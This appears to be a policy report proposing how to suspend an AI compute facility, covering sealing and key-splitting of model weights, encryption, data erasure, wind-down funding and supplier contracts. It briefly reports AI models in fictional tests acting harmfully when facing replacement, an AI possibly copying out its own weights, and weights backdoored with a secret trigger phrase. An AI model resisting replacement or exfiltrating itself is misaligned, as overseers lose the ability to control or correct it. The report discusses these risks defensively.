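Model weights need the most protection and are also the easiest thing to move. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes, so seven copies would fit on one 30-terabyte hard drive. A single 100-gigabit-per-second link could transmit the weights in just over five minutes, but would need just over a year for the 400 petabytes that customers keep at the example facility. A thief using all of the site's outgoing lines could send the weights in eight seconds, while the customers' data would take more than nine days.

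Because the weights are much smaller than customers' data, measuring customers' exports would not reliably reveal stolen weights. A customer exporting 1 petabyte could include the weights and exceed its expected total by only 0.4%. The operator therefore has to disconnect the developer's storage from the outgoing lines before customers start exporting.

In normal operation, a developer can slow the theft of model weights by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. A model that sends out a million text answers an hour, at 4 kilobytes each, needs only about 9 megabits per second. With a limit of 100 megabits per second, stealing 4 terabytes would take 3.7 days, which gives someone a chance to notice.

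No known law specifies what should happen to model weights when a government suspends a compute facility. The arrangements below are a proposal, except where an existing rule is named.

### Why the reason for the suspension matters

A flaw in the building's security is a reason to move the model weights elsewhere, but if the model itself is dangerous, moving them would only spread the danger.

| Reason for the suspension | What may happen to the weights | Who authorizes it |
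|---|---|---|
| The site is insecure | The developer moves them to a secure site and may run them there, or seals them until one is ready | The regulator approves the new site and the method of transfer |
| The model is dangerous | The developer seals every copy, and nobody runs the model except in approved tests | The official who issued the order approves tests; a court approves any erasure |
| The operator has broken an administrative rule | The developer may move them to an approved site and run them there | The developer decides, after notifying the regulator |

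Sealing means encrypting the weights, taking them offline and locking them away so that no single party can use them.

If intruders have broken into the site, they may already have copied the weights, and nobody can undo that. They may also have altered the weights, for example by training the model to obey a secret phrase. The developer should compare the weights' checksum with one recorded before the break-in. If they differ, it should restore an older copy.

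An order against a dangerous model has to cover every copy. Otherwise, a developer that runs the model at four sites could obey an order at one and keep running it at the other three. Sealing the weights also achieves little if the developer has already published them.

When a facility is suspended for an administrative reason, such as a missed deadline for a safety report, the developer may have done nothing wrong. In that case, there is little reason to keep its model out of use, as long as the site it moves to is at least as secure as the old one.

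A pause in training larger models doesn't fit any of these cases exactly. Finished models could keep running, but the developer would have to seal any partly trained model.

In the first hours of an emergency, officials may not know what has gone wrong. Sealing is then safer, because they can lift a seal the next day but may not be able to recall a model that has moved. The developer will lose revenue while the seal is in place, so it will have a strong interest in calling the problem administrative. The order should therefore give the reason in writing and name who can change it.

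### Sealing the weights step by step

The developer first saves the model. If training is finished, the weights are enough. If not, the developer also saves the training state, which includes a more precise copy of the weights and the running averages that determine how much to adjust each one. Without the training state, it could run the half-trained model but would probably have to repeat some of the training. With a common training method, the precise copy and running averages take 12 bytes per parameter. For a two-trillion-parameter model, that is 24 terabytes in addition to the 4 terabytes of weights. Sending all 28 terabytes over a 100-gigabit link would take about 37 minutes.

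The next job is to list every copy of the weights. If half of the developer's 60,000 chips answer users' requests and each running copy of the model needs 64 chips, there are nearly 470 copies in the chips' memory. These disappear when the power goes off, but the servers may also keep the weights on local drives so that they can restart quickly. There will also be backups, earlier saved versions, engineers' test copies and versions trained for particular customers. Some copies may be compressed. At half a byte per parameter, the model shrinks to 1 terabyte and can still do most of what the original does.

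The developer should not use the suspended model, or AI agents based on it, to make this list. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes tests using fictional scenarios in which some Claude models behaved harmfully when they were about to be replaced and had no other recourse. Ordinary file-search software can make the list without that risk.

The developer then encrypts the archive with a new random key, created on a computer that has never been connected to a network. The developer should store two encrypted copies in different places, in case one is damaged.

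From then on, a custody log records everyone who handles the archive. Each entry gives the time, the people present, what they did and the archive's checksum. It also contains a checksum of the previous entry, so anyone who changed an old entry would have to change all the later ones. If several organizations hold copies of the log, they would notice the change.

The drives go into a locked cage that nobody can enter alone. Guards also have to account for faulty drives that technicians remove, since these drives may still contain readable data.

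*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, defines five levels of protection for weights. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The highest level is very hard to reach while a model is in use, because thousands of chips need the weights and many employees work on the systems around them. A sealed archive needs no network connection and only a few visits a year, so it could be much safer than the running model was, as long as funding for its guards continues.

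Finally, engineers from the developer and the regulator restore the archive on an offline machine and check that its checksum matches the original. If the order allows it, they also run a few standard questions through the model and compare the answers with earlier ones. No one should erase the other copies until these checks are complete. The engineers should repeat the check every year, because drives can fail in storage.

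Customers' data needs encryption too, but each customer should hold its own key. The operator can then store a hospital's scans for months without being able to read them. The customer must keep a copy of the key outside the facility, since a backup in another city is useless if the only key is on a server in the suspended building.

### Splitting the key among five holders

If one person holds the whole key to the archive, that person can open it alone, and losing the key would lock everyone out. The usual solution is to split the key into shares, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In a three-of-five arrangement, any three shares are enough to recover the key.

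The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the key is the number 42. A computer picks two other numbers at random, say 5 and 2, and writes the formula 42 + 5x + 2x². It gives each holder the result for one value of x:

| Holder | x | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 49 |
| Operator | 2 | 60 |
| Regulator | 3 | 75 |
| Court | 4 | 94 |
| Independent custodian, such as a bank with a vault | 5 | 117 |

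The computer then deletes the formula and the key. To recover the key, three holders find the parabola that passes through their points and calculate its value at x = 0. The developer, the operator and the regulator would get 3 × 49 − 3 × 60 + 75 = 42. The regulator, the court and the custodian would also get 42, from 10 × 75 − 15 × 94 + 6 × 117.

Real keys are much larger, up to 78 digits long. Real systems also keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime number, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

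With these holders, the developer and the operator could not open the archive without help from a public body or the custodian. The regulator and the court could not open it by themselves either, which should reassure a developer that fears the government will take the model. The safeguard depends heavily on the custodian's independence, because adding its share would allow either pair to open the archive.

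Choosing three is a compromise. Suppose each share has a 5% chance of being stolen and a separate 5% chance of being lost over the life of the archive.

| Shares needed | Chance that thieves can open the archive | Chance that nobody can open it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder has the whole key | 5% | 5% |
| Any two of five | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Any four of five | 0.003% | 2.3% |

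For a dangerous model, a government might prefer to require four of the five shares, since losing the archive would be better than letting someone steal it. These figures assume that the five risks are independent. The figures would be much worse if all the holders kept their shares in the same brand of digital safe and someone found a flaw in it.

Splitting the key doesn't help if someone copied the weights before the archive was sealed. The holders also have to reassemble the key to open the archive, so they should do this on an offline computer, with witnesses, and then reseal the archive under a new key.

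### Encryption that has to last

Someone who steals an encrypted archive can keep it for years and wait for a way to break the encryption. The National Security Agency warned in early December 2026 that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" for this purpose, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Stolen weights will probably lose commercial value as newer models appear, but some of a dangerous model's capabilities may stay dangerous, and patients' records will remain sensitive for decades.

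The risk from quantum computers, which could do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers, depends on the type of encryption. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a file, and with a 256-bit key it should withstand even a large quantum computer. Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never shared a secret agree on a key over a network. A large quantum computer would be able to break most older public-key methods, so post-quantum methods replace them with mathematics meant to resist such a machine.

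Developers may no longer be able to wait for quantum computers to get closer before moving to post-quantum cryptography. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and their critical systems sooner.

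The NSA gave operators a list of cryptographic methods to look for. The list included the most common elliptic curves, a widely used type of public-key cryptography, but not RSA, an older type. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from this that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. The NSA's guidance does not say that any of the listed methods has been broken.

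In the same week, Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM (for agreeing on keys) and ML-DSA (for digital signatures). According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, the company said its method posed no practical danger but left it "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards" in the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. Valsorda called the result completely theoretical and thought it a good sign that the AI companies had looked and found nothing worse.

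The developer can avoid most of this uncertainty for the archive by encrypting it with a 256-bit symmetric key and having couriers deliver the five key shares by hand, which removes the need for public-key encryption. Shamir's method doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, so no advance in mathematics or computing would let someone recover the key from two shares.

A transfer to another site over a network needs public-key methods. The developer can use a hybrid, which combines an older method with the post-quantum ML-KEM so that an attacker would have to break both. Valsorda notes that the NSA now accepts hybrids, which it used to recommend against. The custody log also needs post-quantum signatures, because someone who could forge older signatures could rewrite the log.

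The developer should also be able to replace the encryption later. Cloud systems commonly encrypt each file with a symmetric key and then encrypt that small key with another method. If the second method fails, the operator can encrypt the keys again within hours, without reprocessing all 400 petabytes of customers' data. This doesn't protect copies that a thief has already taken, so post-quantum encryption has to be in place before the data is stored or sent.

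The US government's timetable is slower. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order of June 2026 set a deadline of 2030 for moving key exchange on the most important systems to post-quantum methods, and 2031 for digital signatures. An archive created in 2027 should use post-quantum methods without waiting for those dates. Providers that can handle the new methods should become easier to find. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, supported moving to the new standards as soon as possible.

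### Erasing the copies left behind

Once the archive has passed its checks, the developer can erase the other copies, unless investigators need them. Ordinary deletion often removes only a file's entry in the drive's index, and the data stays until something overwrites it.

The current American guidance is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) revised in September 2025 to replace a version from 2014. NIST defines sanitization as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". There are three methods, according to a summary by Cyber Compliance Watch:

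- **Clear** overwrites the storage that users can reach, which stops casual attempts at recovery.
- **Purge** uses stronger techniques that hold up against a laboratory.
- **Destroy** ruins the drive itself, for example by shredding or burning it.

The facility should plan for a foreign intelligence service trying to recover the model weights, so clearing the drives is not enough. Shredding them is the surest method, but it would be expensive. If the 30,000 chips that answer requests sit eight to a server, about 3,750 servers might have parts of the weights on their drives. Purging those drives and shredding only the faulty ones would cost much less, and the facility could reuse the purged drives when it reopened.

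An operator can purge a drive by cryptographic erasure, which means destroying the encryption key and leaving the unreadable data in place. This is especially useful when many customers share the same drives, because the operator can erase one customer's data without touching the rest if each customer has a separate key. However, it works only if the data was encrypted from the start and no copy of the key survives. Even a copy protected by an old public-key method could expose the data if someone later broke that method.

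Erasure is also hard to prove. An inspector can test a sample of drives and compare their serial numbers with the operator's records, but can't rule out unrecorded copies.

### Keeping evidence and deleting private data

The duty to erase a departed customer's data, such as the one in the EU's Data Act, can conflict with an investigation. If intruders entered the example facility through a server that also stored hospital scans, investigators would need that server's login records and perhaps an exact copy of its drives, but they probably wouldn't need the scans on a thousand other servers.

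The regulator could therefore give investigators a fixed period, such as 30 days, to copy what they need under seal. The operator would delete the rest at the customer's request. European privacy law already allows an organization to refuse a deletion request if it needs the data for a legal claim. The sealed evidence should have its own deletion date, which a court could extend.

Conversations between users and a dangerous model may be the best evidence of what it did, but they may also contain people's medical or legal secrets. Under a court's supervision, investigators could search the conversations for particular events instead of reading them all.

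### The developer's property

Sealing the weights stops a developer from using what may be its most valuable possession, but it doesn't transfer ownership, a distinction worth stating in the order. The developer keeps a share of the key and can be present whenever anyone opens the archive. The government may not use the model for its own purposes or show it to a competitor. These assurances give the developer less reason to hide a copy.

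The developer should also be able to ask a court to review a long seal. A six-month seal might destroy most of the model's commercial value, even if the court later found the model safe. Erasure needs stronger safeguards than sealing because nobody can reverse it. A government should normally need a court's approval before erasing a developer's only copy.

### Whether to keep a dangerous model at all

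In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on older models, users who value particular models, and the possibility that models have interests. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process under this policy, on 5 January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

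Haggstrom argued in *On model weight preservation* that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights could be reckless if a model turned out to be extremely dangerous, because someone outside the company might steal the weights or an AI system might copy them out. In that case, Haggstrom argued, Anthropic should break the promise. The promise is voluntary, so a lawful order to erase a model would presumably override it.

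Investigators may need to keep a dangerous model for a while to find out why it caused harm and whether other models have the same fault. But the longer it is kept, the more likely it is to be stolen. If an archive has a 1% chance of being stolen each year, the chance is nearly 10% over ten years and about 26% over thirty.

A reasonable compromise is to seal the model's weights for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and then erase them unless a court or regulator finds a specific reason to keep them. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might justify a much shorter period. Investigators could save test results and records of the model's behavior, which would be far less useful to a thief than the weights. If a model was suspended only because its building was insecure, there is no safety reason to erase the weights, and the developer can keep them indefinitely.

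### Megaupload's stranded files

On 19 January 2012, American authorities shut down Megaupload, a file-sharing site whose owners they accused of copyright infringement on a huge scale. Many people had stored their own files on the site, including Kyle Goodwin, who used it to back up videos from his business covering high school sports in Ohio. The shutdown locked him and all other users out, according to EFF, the digital rights group that represented him in court.

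Most of the dispute concerned Carpathia Hosting, which had rented 1,103 servers to Megaupload. The servers held about 25 petabytes of data, and Perry (2012) reported in *Company* that up to 66 million users had files on them. The authorities copied what they wanted and left the servers where they were. Eight days after the raid, they announced that they had finished and that Carpathia controlled the servers again.

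Carpathia owned the machines but had no access to the files on them, so it could only delete the data. Carpathia Hosting told the court in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012) that it was paying about $9,000 a day to keep the servers running and had spent more than $500,000 by late March. It was about to move them to its own building, which would cost $65,000 up front and then $37,000 a month.

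Four parties had an interest in the data. Megaupload wanted it for its defense and to return files to its users. EFF wanted lawful users to get their files back. The Motion Picture Association of America, which represents film studios, wanted the evidence preserved for possible lawsuits. The government said it didn't need the servers but objected to Megaupload having them. That objection blocked a proposed $1 million sale to Megaupload, according to TorrentFreak's *Megaupload host refuses to delete user data and evidence* (2012).

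Carpathia asked the court to make someone take the servers, make the interested parties pay for them, or let Carpathia delete the data after a short period of access. The government opposed the request in its *Response of the United States to Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012), calling the matter a private contract dispute. Prosecutors suggested that the $37,000 a month might be only a bookkeeping entry for space that would otherwise be empty. They also argued that Carpathia should not be paid from the assets seized from Megaupload, because victims might be entitled to that money.

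Prosecutors called Goodwin's situation "unfortunate" but said users could sue in the civil courts. They pointed out that Megaupload's own terms had warned users not to keep their only copy of a file there. They refused to hand over the servers because the defendants might have moved them abroad or used them to start again, and because some of the files might have been illegal images of children.

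Users whose files were in Europe fared worse. LeaseWeb, a Dutch company, deleted all the Megaupload data on its 630 servers. It said it had stored the data for over a year at its own expense and that nobody had asked for access or for the files to be kept. Megaupload's founder, Kim Dotcom, replied that his lawyers had repeatedly asked LeaseWeb to keep them, according to the Star Tribune's *Megaupload founder Kim Dotcom 'in tears' after European firm deletes files* (2013). LeaseWeb began reusing the servers in February 2013, as International Business Times reported in *Largest Data Massacre in Internet History*, but the deletion did not make the news until June.

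Megaupload is an imperfect comparison. The government believed that many of its files were illegal, whereas most customers of a suspended AI facility would be under no suspicion. Storing data is also cheaper now. Carpathia's servers held an average of about 23 terabytes each, less than one large modern hard drive can hold. But the example facility has 16 times as much data as Carpathia did, and a suspension order that covered only the machines would leave its operator in much the same position as Carpathia.

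The order could prevent most of these disputes by naming the person responsible for the data, specifying who pays for storage until a court decides otherwise, and setting a deadline for customers to collect their files. The operator could send all requests to keep data to a single public register and give 60 days' written notice before deleting anything, to avoid a dispute like the one over LeaseWeb.

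## Paying for the wind-down and keeping staff and suppliers

An order that makes a company pay for storage is of little use if the company has run out of money. A suspended operator loses most of its income when the order takes effect, but it still has to pay rent, interest, guards and engineers. No known law requires a compute operator to set money aside for these costs. The arrangements for compute facilities below are proposals, except where an existing rule or bill is named.

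### What 90 days would cost

Suppose the operator of the example facility owns the chips and rents them out at $2 an hour each. At full use, 100,000 chips earn $144 million in a 30-day month. During the suspension, only the 2,000 chips kept running for critical public services earn anything, about $2.9 million a month.

A much smaller fall in income can make a data center unprofitable. According to Computer Weekly, the British arm of Sungard Availability Services reported that revenue at some sites no longer covered fixed lease and energy costs after some of the company's customers cut their spending during the pandemic.

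The suspended site might still draw 20 megawatts. The retained capacity would use 6, and the other 14 are a generous allowance for customers' storage, the outgoing lines, cooling and security systems. At $80 per megawatt-hour, the full 20 megawatts would cost about $1.15 million a month. The prices and staff numbers in this budget are assumptions, except for the interest rate.

| Cost over 90 days | Assumption | $ million |
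|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 20 MW at $80 per megawatt-hour | 3.5 |
| Staff | 200 people at $15,000 a month each | 9.0 |
| Retention pay | Half as much again for staff who stay | 4.5 |
| Guards | 60 people at $7,000 a month each | 1.3 |
| Network lines and storage repairs | $1 million a month | 3.0 |
| Help for customers who are moving | 100 engineers for 500 hours at $200 an hour | 10.0 |
| Cost of the wind-down | | about 31 |
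| Rent for the building | $100 a month per kilowatt of capacity | 60.0 |
| Charge for reserved power | $10 a month per kilowatt on 160 MW | 4.8 |
| Interest | $3 billion borrowed at 11% a year | 82.5 |
| Total | | about 179 |

The interest rate is roughly what the cloud company CoreWeave paid on a $7.5 billion loan facility announced in 2024, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*. The charge for reserved power reflects contracts that require a data center to pay for electricity it doesn't use. Ohio approved such terms in 2025 for sites of 25 megawatts or more, according to Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers*.

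The wind-down costs $31 million, less than the site normally earns in a week. Rent, reserved power and interest add $148 million, for a total of $179 million. A plan needs to have only the $31 million ready, protected so that nobody else can take it, along with an arrangement that makes the landlord and lenders wait for the rest.

### 2e2's ten days of money

2e2, a British company that ran data centers and other computer services, had neither. In January 2013 it went into administration, a procedure in which outside specialists take control of an insolvent company. The administrators, from FTI Consulting, kept services going until the cash ran out. They then dismissed more than 600 of the 2,000 staff and asked the data center customers for money, as Digital Health reported.

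2e2's administrators wanted £960,000 from customers to keep the company's data centers running from 6 to 15 February, according to The Register's *Stricken 2e2 threatens data centres* (2013). The 20 largest customers were to pay £40,000 each and the others £4,000 plus tax. Customers had until 5 p.m. on 8 February to agree, or they might lose service immediately.

The administrators also warned that customers might need up to 16 weeks to move their data. At £96,000 a day, that would have cost about £10.8 million, eleven times what they were asking for. ChannelBiz's *2e2 Admins Ask Customers To Cough Up To Keep Data Centre Lights* (2013) lists staff as the largest item, at about £253,000, compared with £33,000 for rent, property taxes and utility bills. The listed items add up to only about £600,000 of the total.

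Digital Health reported that one customer, Sussex Partnership, an NHS trust with a £36.8 million contract, paid its £40,000 but still moved out. A group of London health bodies refused to pay £4,000. It offered temporary contracts to the former 2e2 staff it needed and had its own help desk running in under 24 hours.

On 15 February, the last day the appeal covered, an investor took over the two data centers and hired the telecoms company Daisy Group to run them. Daisy said it would keep all 150 data center staff, and several hundred customers remained, according to The Register's *Daisy Group battles to keep 2e2 managed services user base* (2013). By then several of the biggest customers had left.

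In another case, the trustees of KPNQwest, a bankrupt European network company, gave its 100,000 corporate customers from Thursday to Monday to pay their bills or lose the network (Pinsent Masons' *KPNQwest bankruptcy could cause network chaos*). Such appeals favor customers who can pay quickly, and each customer has a reason to let the others pay. 2e2 also had a buyer that could lawfully run its machines, which a suspended facility would lack.

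### Ways to secure the money

An operator could secure its $31 million in at least six ways. They differ most in what happens if it becomes insolvent.

| Form | How it works | If the operator becomes insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust fund | The operator pays cash to an independent trustee in advance | The trustee still has whatever the operator paid in |
| Surety bond | A guarantor, often an insurer, promises to pay if the operator doesn't | The guarantor pays, then tries to recover the money |
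| Parent guarantee | The operator's parent company promises to pay | The promise is worth only as much as the parent |
| Insurance | An insurer covers the cost of a suspension | The insurer pays if the policy covers that kind of order |
| Industry levy | All operators pay into a shared fund | The fund pays, unless other suspensions have emptied it |
| Public money | The government pays and sends the operator a bill | The government becomes one more creditor |

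A trust fund is the most reliable option. The operator could fill it in a year by setting aside 3.6 cents from each chip-hour sold at $2. A bond needs less cash. If the guarantor charged 2% a year, a $31 million bond would cost about $620,000 annually. But the law firm Taft's *Decommissioning Security for Data Centers and Other Commercial Development* warns that bonds often depend on tightly defined triggers and can be hard to obtain for very long obligations. The bond should therefore name the suspension order as the trigger, so that nobody has to prove first that the operator has defaulted.

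Insurance is weaker because ordinary business interruption policies usually require physical damage, and an insurer might refuse to pay for a suspension the operator caused. An industry levy spreads the cost, but it would make careful operators pay for careless ones, and a fund big enough for three sites would run out if a security flaw closed five.

The government can provide money quickly but may not get it back, as Britain found after it paid to keep UKCloud running. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) opposes bailing out AI companies if the investment boom collapses, and says any relief should bring the public something in return, such as shares. In a suspension, the government could receive the right to be repaid before the company's lenders.

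A sensible mixture would be cash in trust for the first month (perhaps $12 million) and a bond for the rest. The government would pay only if both failed.

### How nuclear operators save for closure

American nuclear plants have worked this way for decades. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule, *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, a plant's owner must show that it will have the money to decommission the reactor, which means taking it out of service and cleaning up the radioactivity. The owner can fund an account outside its control, either in advance or over the plant's life. It can also use a bond, insurance or, subject to a financial test, a parent company's guarantee.

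The rule sets a minimum by formula. For the largest pressurized-water reactors, the most common American type, it is $105 million in 1986 prices. Each year the owner multiplies that amount by a cost factor weighted 65% to labor, 13% to energy and 22% to waste burial. A regulator could set a similar minimum for compute facilities based on their megawatts, petabytes and number of critical services, and update it for wages and power prices. This would stop an operator from choosing an estimate that is too low.

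Two other details are worth copying. A guarantor must give 90 days' notice before dropping a bond. If the owner can't find an acceptable replacement within 30 days, the guarantor must pay the full amount into the trust before the bond expires. The rule also accepts contracts in which electricity buyers promise to pay for decommissioning whether or not the reactor is running. The frontier developer at the example facility could make the same promise for its 60% of the chips, which would cover about $19 million of the $31 million.

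The decommissioning trust funds for the 94 operating reactors held about $84 billion at the end of 2024, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff found no shortfalls, according to NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding* (2026). NRC's inspector general examined the agency's oversight of the funds after four violations in 2023 and 2024, in which plants spent $266,000 of trust money on work unrelated to decommissioning (Nuclear News' *NRC could improve decommissioning trust fund oversight, OIG reports* (2025)).

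The bankruptcy of FirstEnergy Solutions, which owned nuclear plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania, tested the system in 2018. The NRC and the Justice Department went to court to protect the trusts, and the plants still had to obey NRC rules, as the NRC explained in *FirstEnergy Corp.; FirstEnergy Solutions; FirstEnergy Nuclear Generation, LLC; FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company* (2019). But the Perry plant's trust held only $515.5 million for decommissioning that was expected to cost $651.9 million, RadWaste Monitor reported. The NRC still considered the funding adequate under its rules, which let owners count some future investment growth.

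Relying on the parent company looked riskier. FirstEnergy sought a release from extensive liabilities in its subsidiary's bankruptcy plan. Federal and state agencies objected, and the plan failed, according to Canary Media's *Coal, nuclear cleanup costs central to FirstEnergy’s rejected bankruptcy plan*.

A reactor's owner has decades to save for decommissioning, but a government might suspend a new data center in its first year, so the operator would need full financial security before opening. The money should also be available faster. Until decommissioning begins, a nuclear trustee must wait 30 working days after notifying the NRC before paying out, while a wind-down trustee should release the first payment on the day of the suspension order.

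### Bonds for demolishing data centers

The closest proposals for data centers concern abandoned buildings. Susquehanna County in Pennsylvania requires owners to clear a data center within 12 months of the end of its useful life and to post a bond for the work, according to Columbia Law School. The Nebraska Legislature's *Natural Resources Session Review 2026* (2026) describes a requirement that owners or operators pay for decommissioning. The clause as proposed in *Amendments to LB1010* (2026) did not require them to set money aside.

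A Kentucky bill, *An Act relating to data centers* (Kentucky General Assembly, 2026), would have required a bond for sites above 50 megawatts on recent farmland, with the amount set by an independent engineer. If a site stopped operating for 30 days, the state could have called in the bond and begun dismantling the site. As worded, the bill makes no exception for a suspension, so a five-week safety order could have led to the demolition of a facility that was supposed to reopen. The bill's last listed action was in committee on 2 March (BillTrack50, 2026).

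Taft argues against requiring demolition bonds for data centers in general, because an empty building with good power connections keeps its value and can become a warehouse. That is a fair point about demolition, but a valuable building doesn't give an operator the cash to pay its engineers during a wind-down. The cost of a 90-day wind-down is also easier to estimate than the cost of demolition in 30 years.

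### Keeping the staff

Engineers at a suspended site know they may lose their jobs, and rival operators will want to hire them. The London health bodies benefited from hiring 2e2's staff within a day, but if every large customer did the same, nobody would be left to help the small ones.

The plan should name the jobs the wind-down depends on and offer retention pay to the people in them. In the budget above, this pay comes to $4.5 million, slightly less than the site earns in a day at full use. The trust should pay it, because a promise from an operator close to bankruptcy won't persuade many people to stay.

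Bonuses based only on time would reward staff for a slow wind-down. The operator could instead pay a third of each bonus when customers have their data, a third when the developer has sealed or moved its model weights, and a third at the end of the 90 days. Contractors need similar terms because guards and cooling technicians often work for other companies, which could send them to another site as soon as a bill was late.

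### Power, networks and landlords

Many supply contracts let the supplier end the contract if the customer becomes insolvent, defaults or loses its license. A suspension could trigger any of these clauses. If the network provider did this, customers couldn't download their data, however well the operator had prepared the export.

In Britain, the *Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020* stops most suppliers from ending a contract because the customer has entered an insolvency procedure. BDO's *The prohibition of ipso facto clauses* explains that these suppliers can't demand payment of old debts as a condition of continuing, but can still leave if new bills go unpaid. The protection therefore works only if the operator has cash to pay those bills. Customers of an insolvent provider remain free to leave, according to Wright Hassall's *Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020 imposes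 significant changes on supply contracts*.

But this protection begins with insolvency, so a suspended operator that was still solvent would not have it and might have to go bankrupt to get it.

### Lenders with claims on the chips

Lenders are harder to retain because they can seize the machines. Quinn Emanuel explains that CoreWeave's lenders have claims on both its chips and its customer contracts. A suspension would stop the chips from earning revenue and might let customers cancel their contracts, so both kinds of collateral would lose value at once.

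The operator may rent its building from an owner that has its own debts. Meta leases its Hyperion data center in Louisiana from a separate company that borrowed about $27 billion. Google agreed to pay a fee or take over the lease if Fluidstack, the tenant of a New York data center, defaults. A guarantee like Google's could keep a landlord patient during a suspension, if the agreement covers one.

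At 2e2, the equipment belonged to a leasing arm of HP. A customer that wanted its server had to identify it, pay what was still owed on it and have HP transfer the lease, according to a source quoted by The Register. At an AI facility, a lender might also remove machines that still hold model weights or patients' scans. Lenders should have to wait until the operator has erased the drives.

Waiting costs lenders money because chips lose value quickly. Suppose the example facility's chips and servers cost $4 billion and lose 30% of that in the first year. They would be worth about $3.7 billion after 90 days, well above the $3 billion loan, but only $2.8 billion after a year, less than the loan. Lenders could reasonably accept a three-month pause, but a longer one would need regular interest payments or a court's approval.

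### What a pause on termination would say

American bank rules already delay counterparties' right to end derivatives and similar contracts with a financial company that enters one of the special procedures for failed firms. The delay gives the authorities time to move the contracts to a solvent company (Federal Reserve Board, 2017).

The pause is short. If a bank's parent has guaranteed its derivatives and then goes bankrupt, eCFR's *Insolvency proceedings* bars the other party from ending a contract because of the parent's failure until 5 p.m. on the next business day or 48 hours after the case begins, whichever is later. For a parent that failed on a Friday evening, that would normally be Monday at 5 p.m. Even then, the other party can end the contract for that reason only in certain cases, such as when no one still backs the guarantee. It can end the contract at any time if the bank itself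 doesn't pay.

The FDIC has a related power when it takes over a failing financial group. It can keep subsidiaries' contracts in force if it moves the parent's backing for them to a solvent company within one business day, or gives the other parties "adequate protection" (FDIC, 2012). For many other contracts, the other party needs the FDIC's consent to terminate during the first 90 days. If the FDIC doesn't answer a request within 30 days, the regulation treats it as having consented (CustomsMobile).

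The 90-day rule is the better model for compute facilities, because two days might be enough to transfer a derivative but not a hospital's software. For 90 days after a suspension order, a clause could bar suppliers, landlords and lenders from ending their contracts, cutting off service, raising prices or removing equipment because of the order or a default it caused. The wind-down trust would pay for electricity, network service and other new supplies within five days of each bill, and a supplier could leave if it wasn't paid on time. Rent and interest would build up as debts to be paid later.

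A regulator could require operators to put this clause in new contracts, much as American regulators made banks rewrite their derivatives contracts. Applying it to existing contracts would require a statute, as would binding parties that have no contract with the operator, such as the landlord's lender. Lenders would probably charge more for loans with the clause. An extra 0.1 percentage point on $3 billion of loans would cost the operator $3 million a year.

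### If the suspension turns out to be wrongful

A court might decide months later that the government should not have suspended the site. By then the operator would have lost about $423 million in revenue over 90 days, and its customers would have paid to move. A customer that rented 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each, and had to pay $3 elsewhere, would have spent an extra $2.2 million over the same 90 days.

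No known law specifies who would bear those customers' losses. Many cloud contracts excuse the provider when a government order stops the service, so the customers would often have no claim against the operator. The British "last-resort" amendment would also give them no express right to seek compensation in court.

The case for making the government pay is that customers did nothing wrong, and that officials who must pay for mistakes will check their evidence. But a minister facing a $423 million claim might wait too long in a real emergency. Officials have to act on what they know at the time, so a suspension can be reasonable even if the danger turns out not to have existed.

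If a court overturned the order, the law could compensate customers more readily than the operator. Customers would recover their documented moving costs and the extra price of replacement chips, however reasonable the order had seemed. If all 38,000 commercial and public chips that had to stop were replaced at $3 an hour, the extra price would come to about $82 million over 90 days, a fifth of the operator's lost revenue. The operator would recover its losses only if officials had acted unreasonably on the evidence they had. If the operator had caused the mistake, for example by giving inspectors false records, the government could reclaim the customers' compensation from the operator.

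Customers should not have to wait for the judgment to receive any money. The government could advance part of their moving costs within weeks and settle the rest after the judgment. It could pay less to a customer that had ignored a duty to keep a backup, since full compensation would remove much of the reason to keep one.

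## Shutting the facility down in order and restarting it

Cutting the power to a running AI site can corrupt customers' files, leave AI agents' work half finished and disturb the electricity grid. Shutting systems down in a sensible order avoids most of these problems, and the urgent steps can take less than an hour. No known law sets out such an order for compute facilities, so the sequence below is a proposal. Grid rules for large data centers are more developed, and some could take effect in 2027.

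### From the order to standstill

| Step | Who does it | What shows that it is done |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the order | Operator's duty manager | Record of a call back to the regulator |
| Put one person in charge | Operator | Name and deputy in the log |
| Notify customers | Operator, cloud provider and resellers | Replies from critical services, receipts from the rest |
| Refuse new jobs | Cloud provider and developer | The system rejects a test job |
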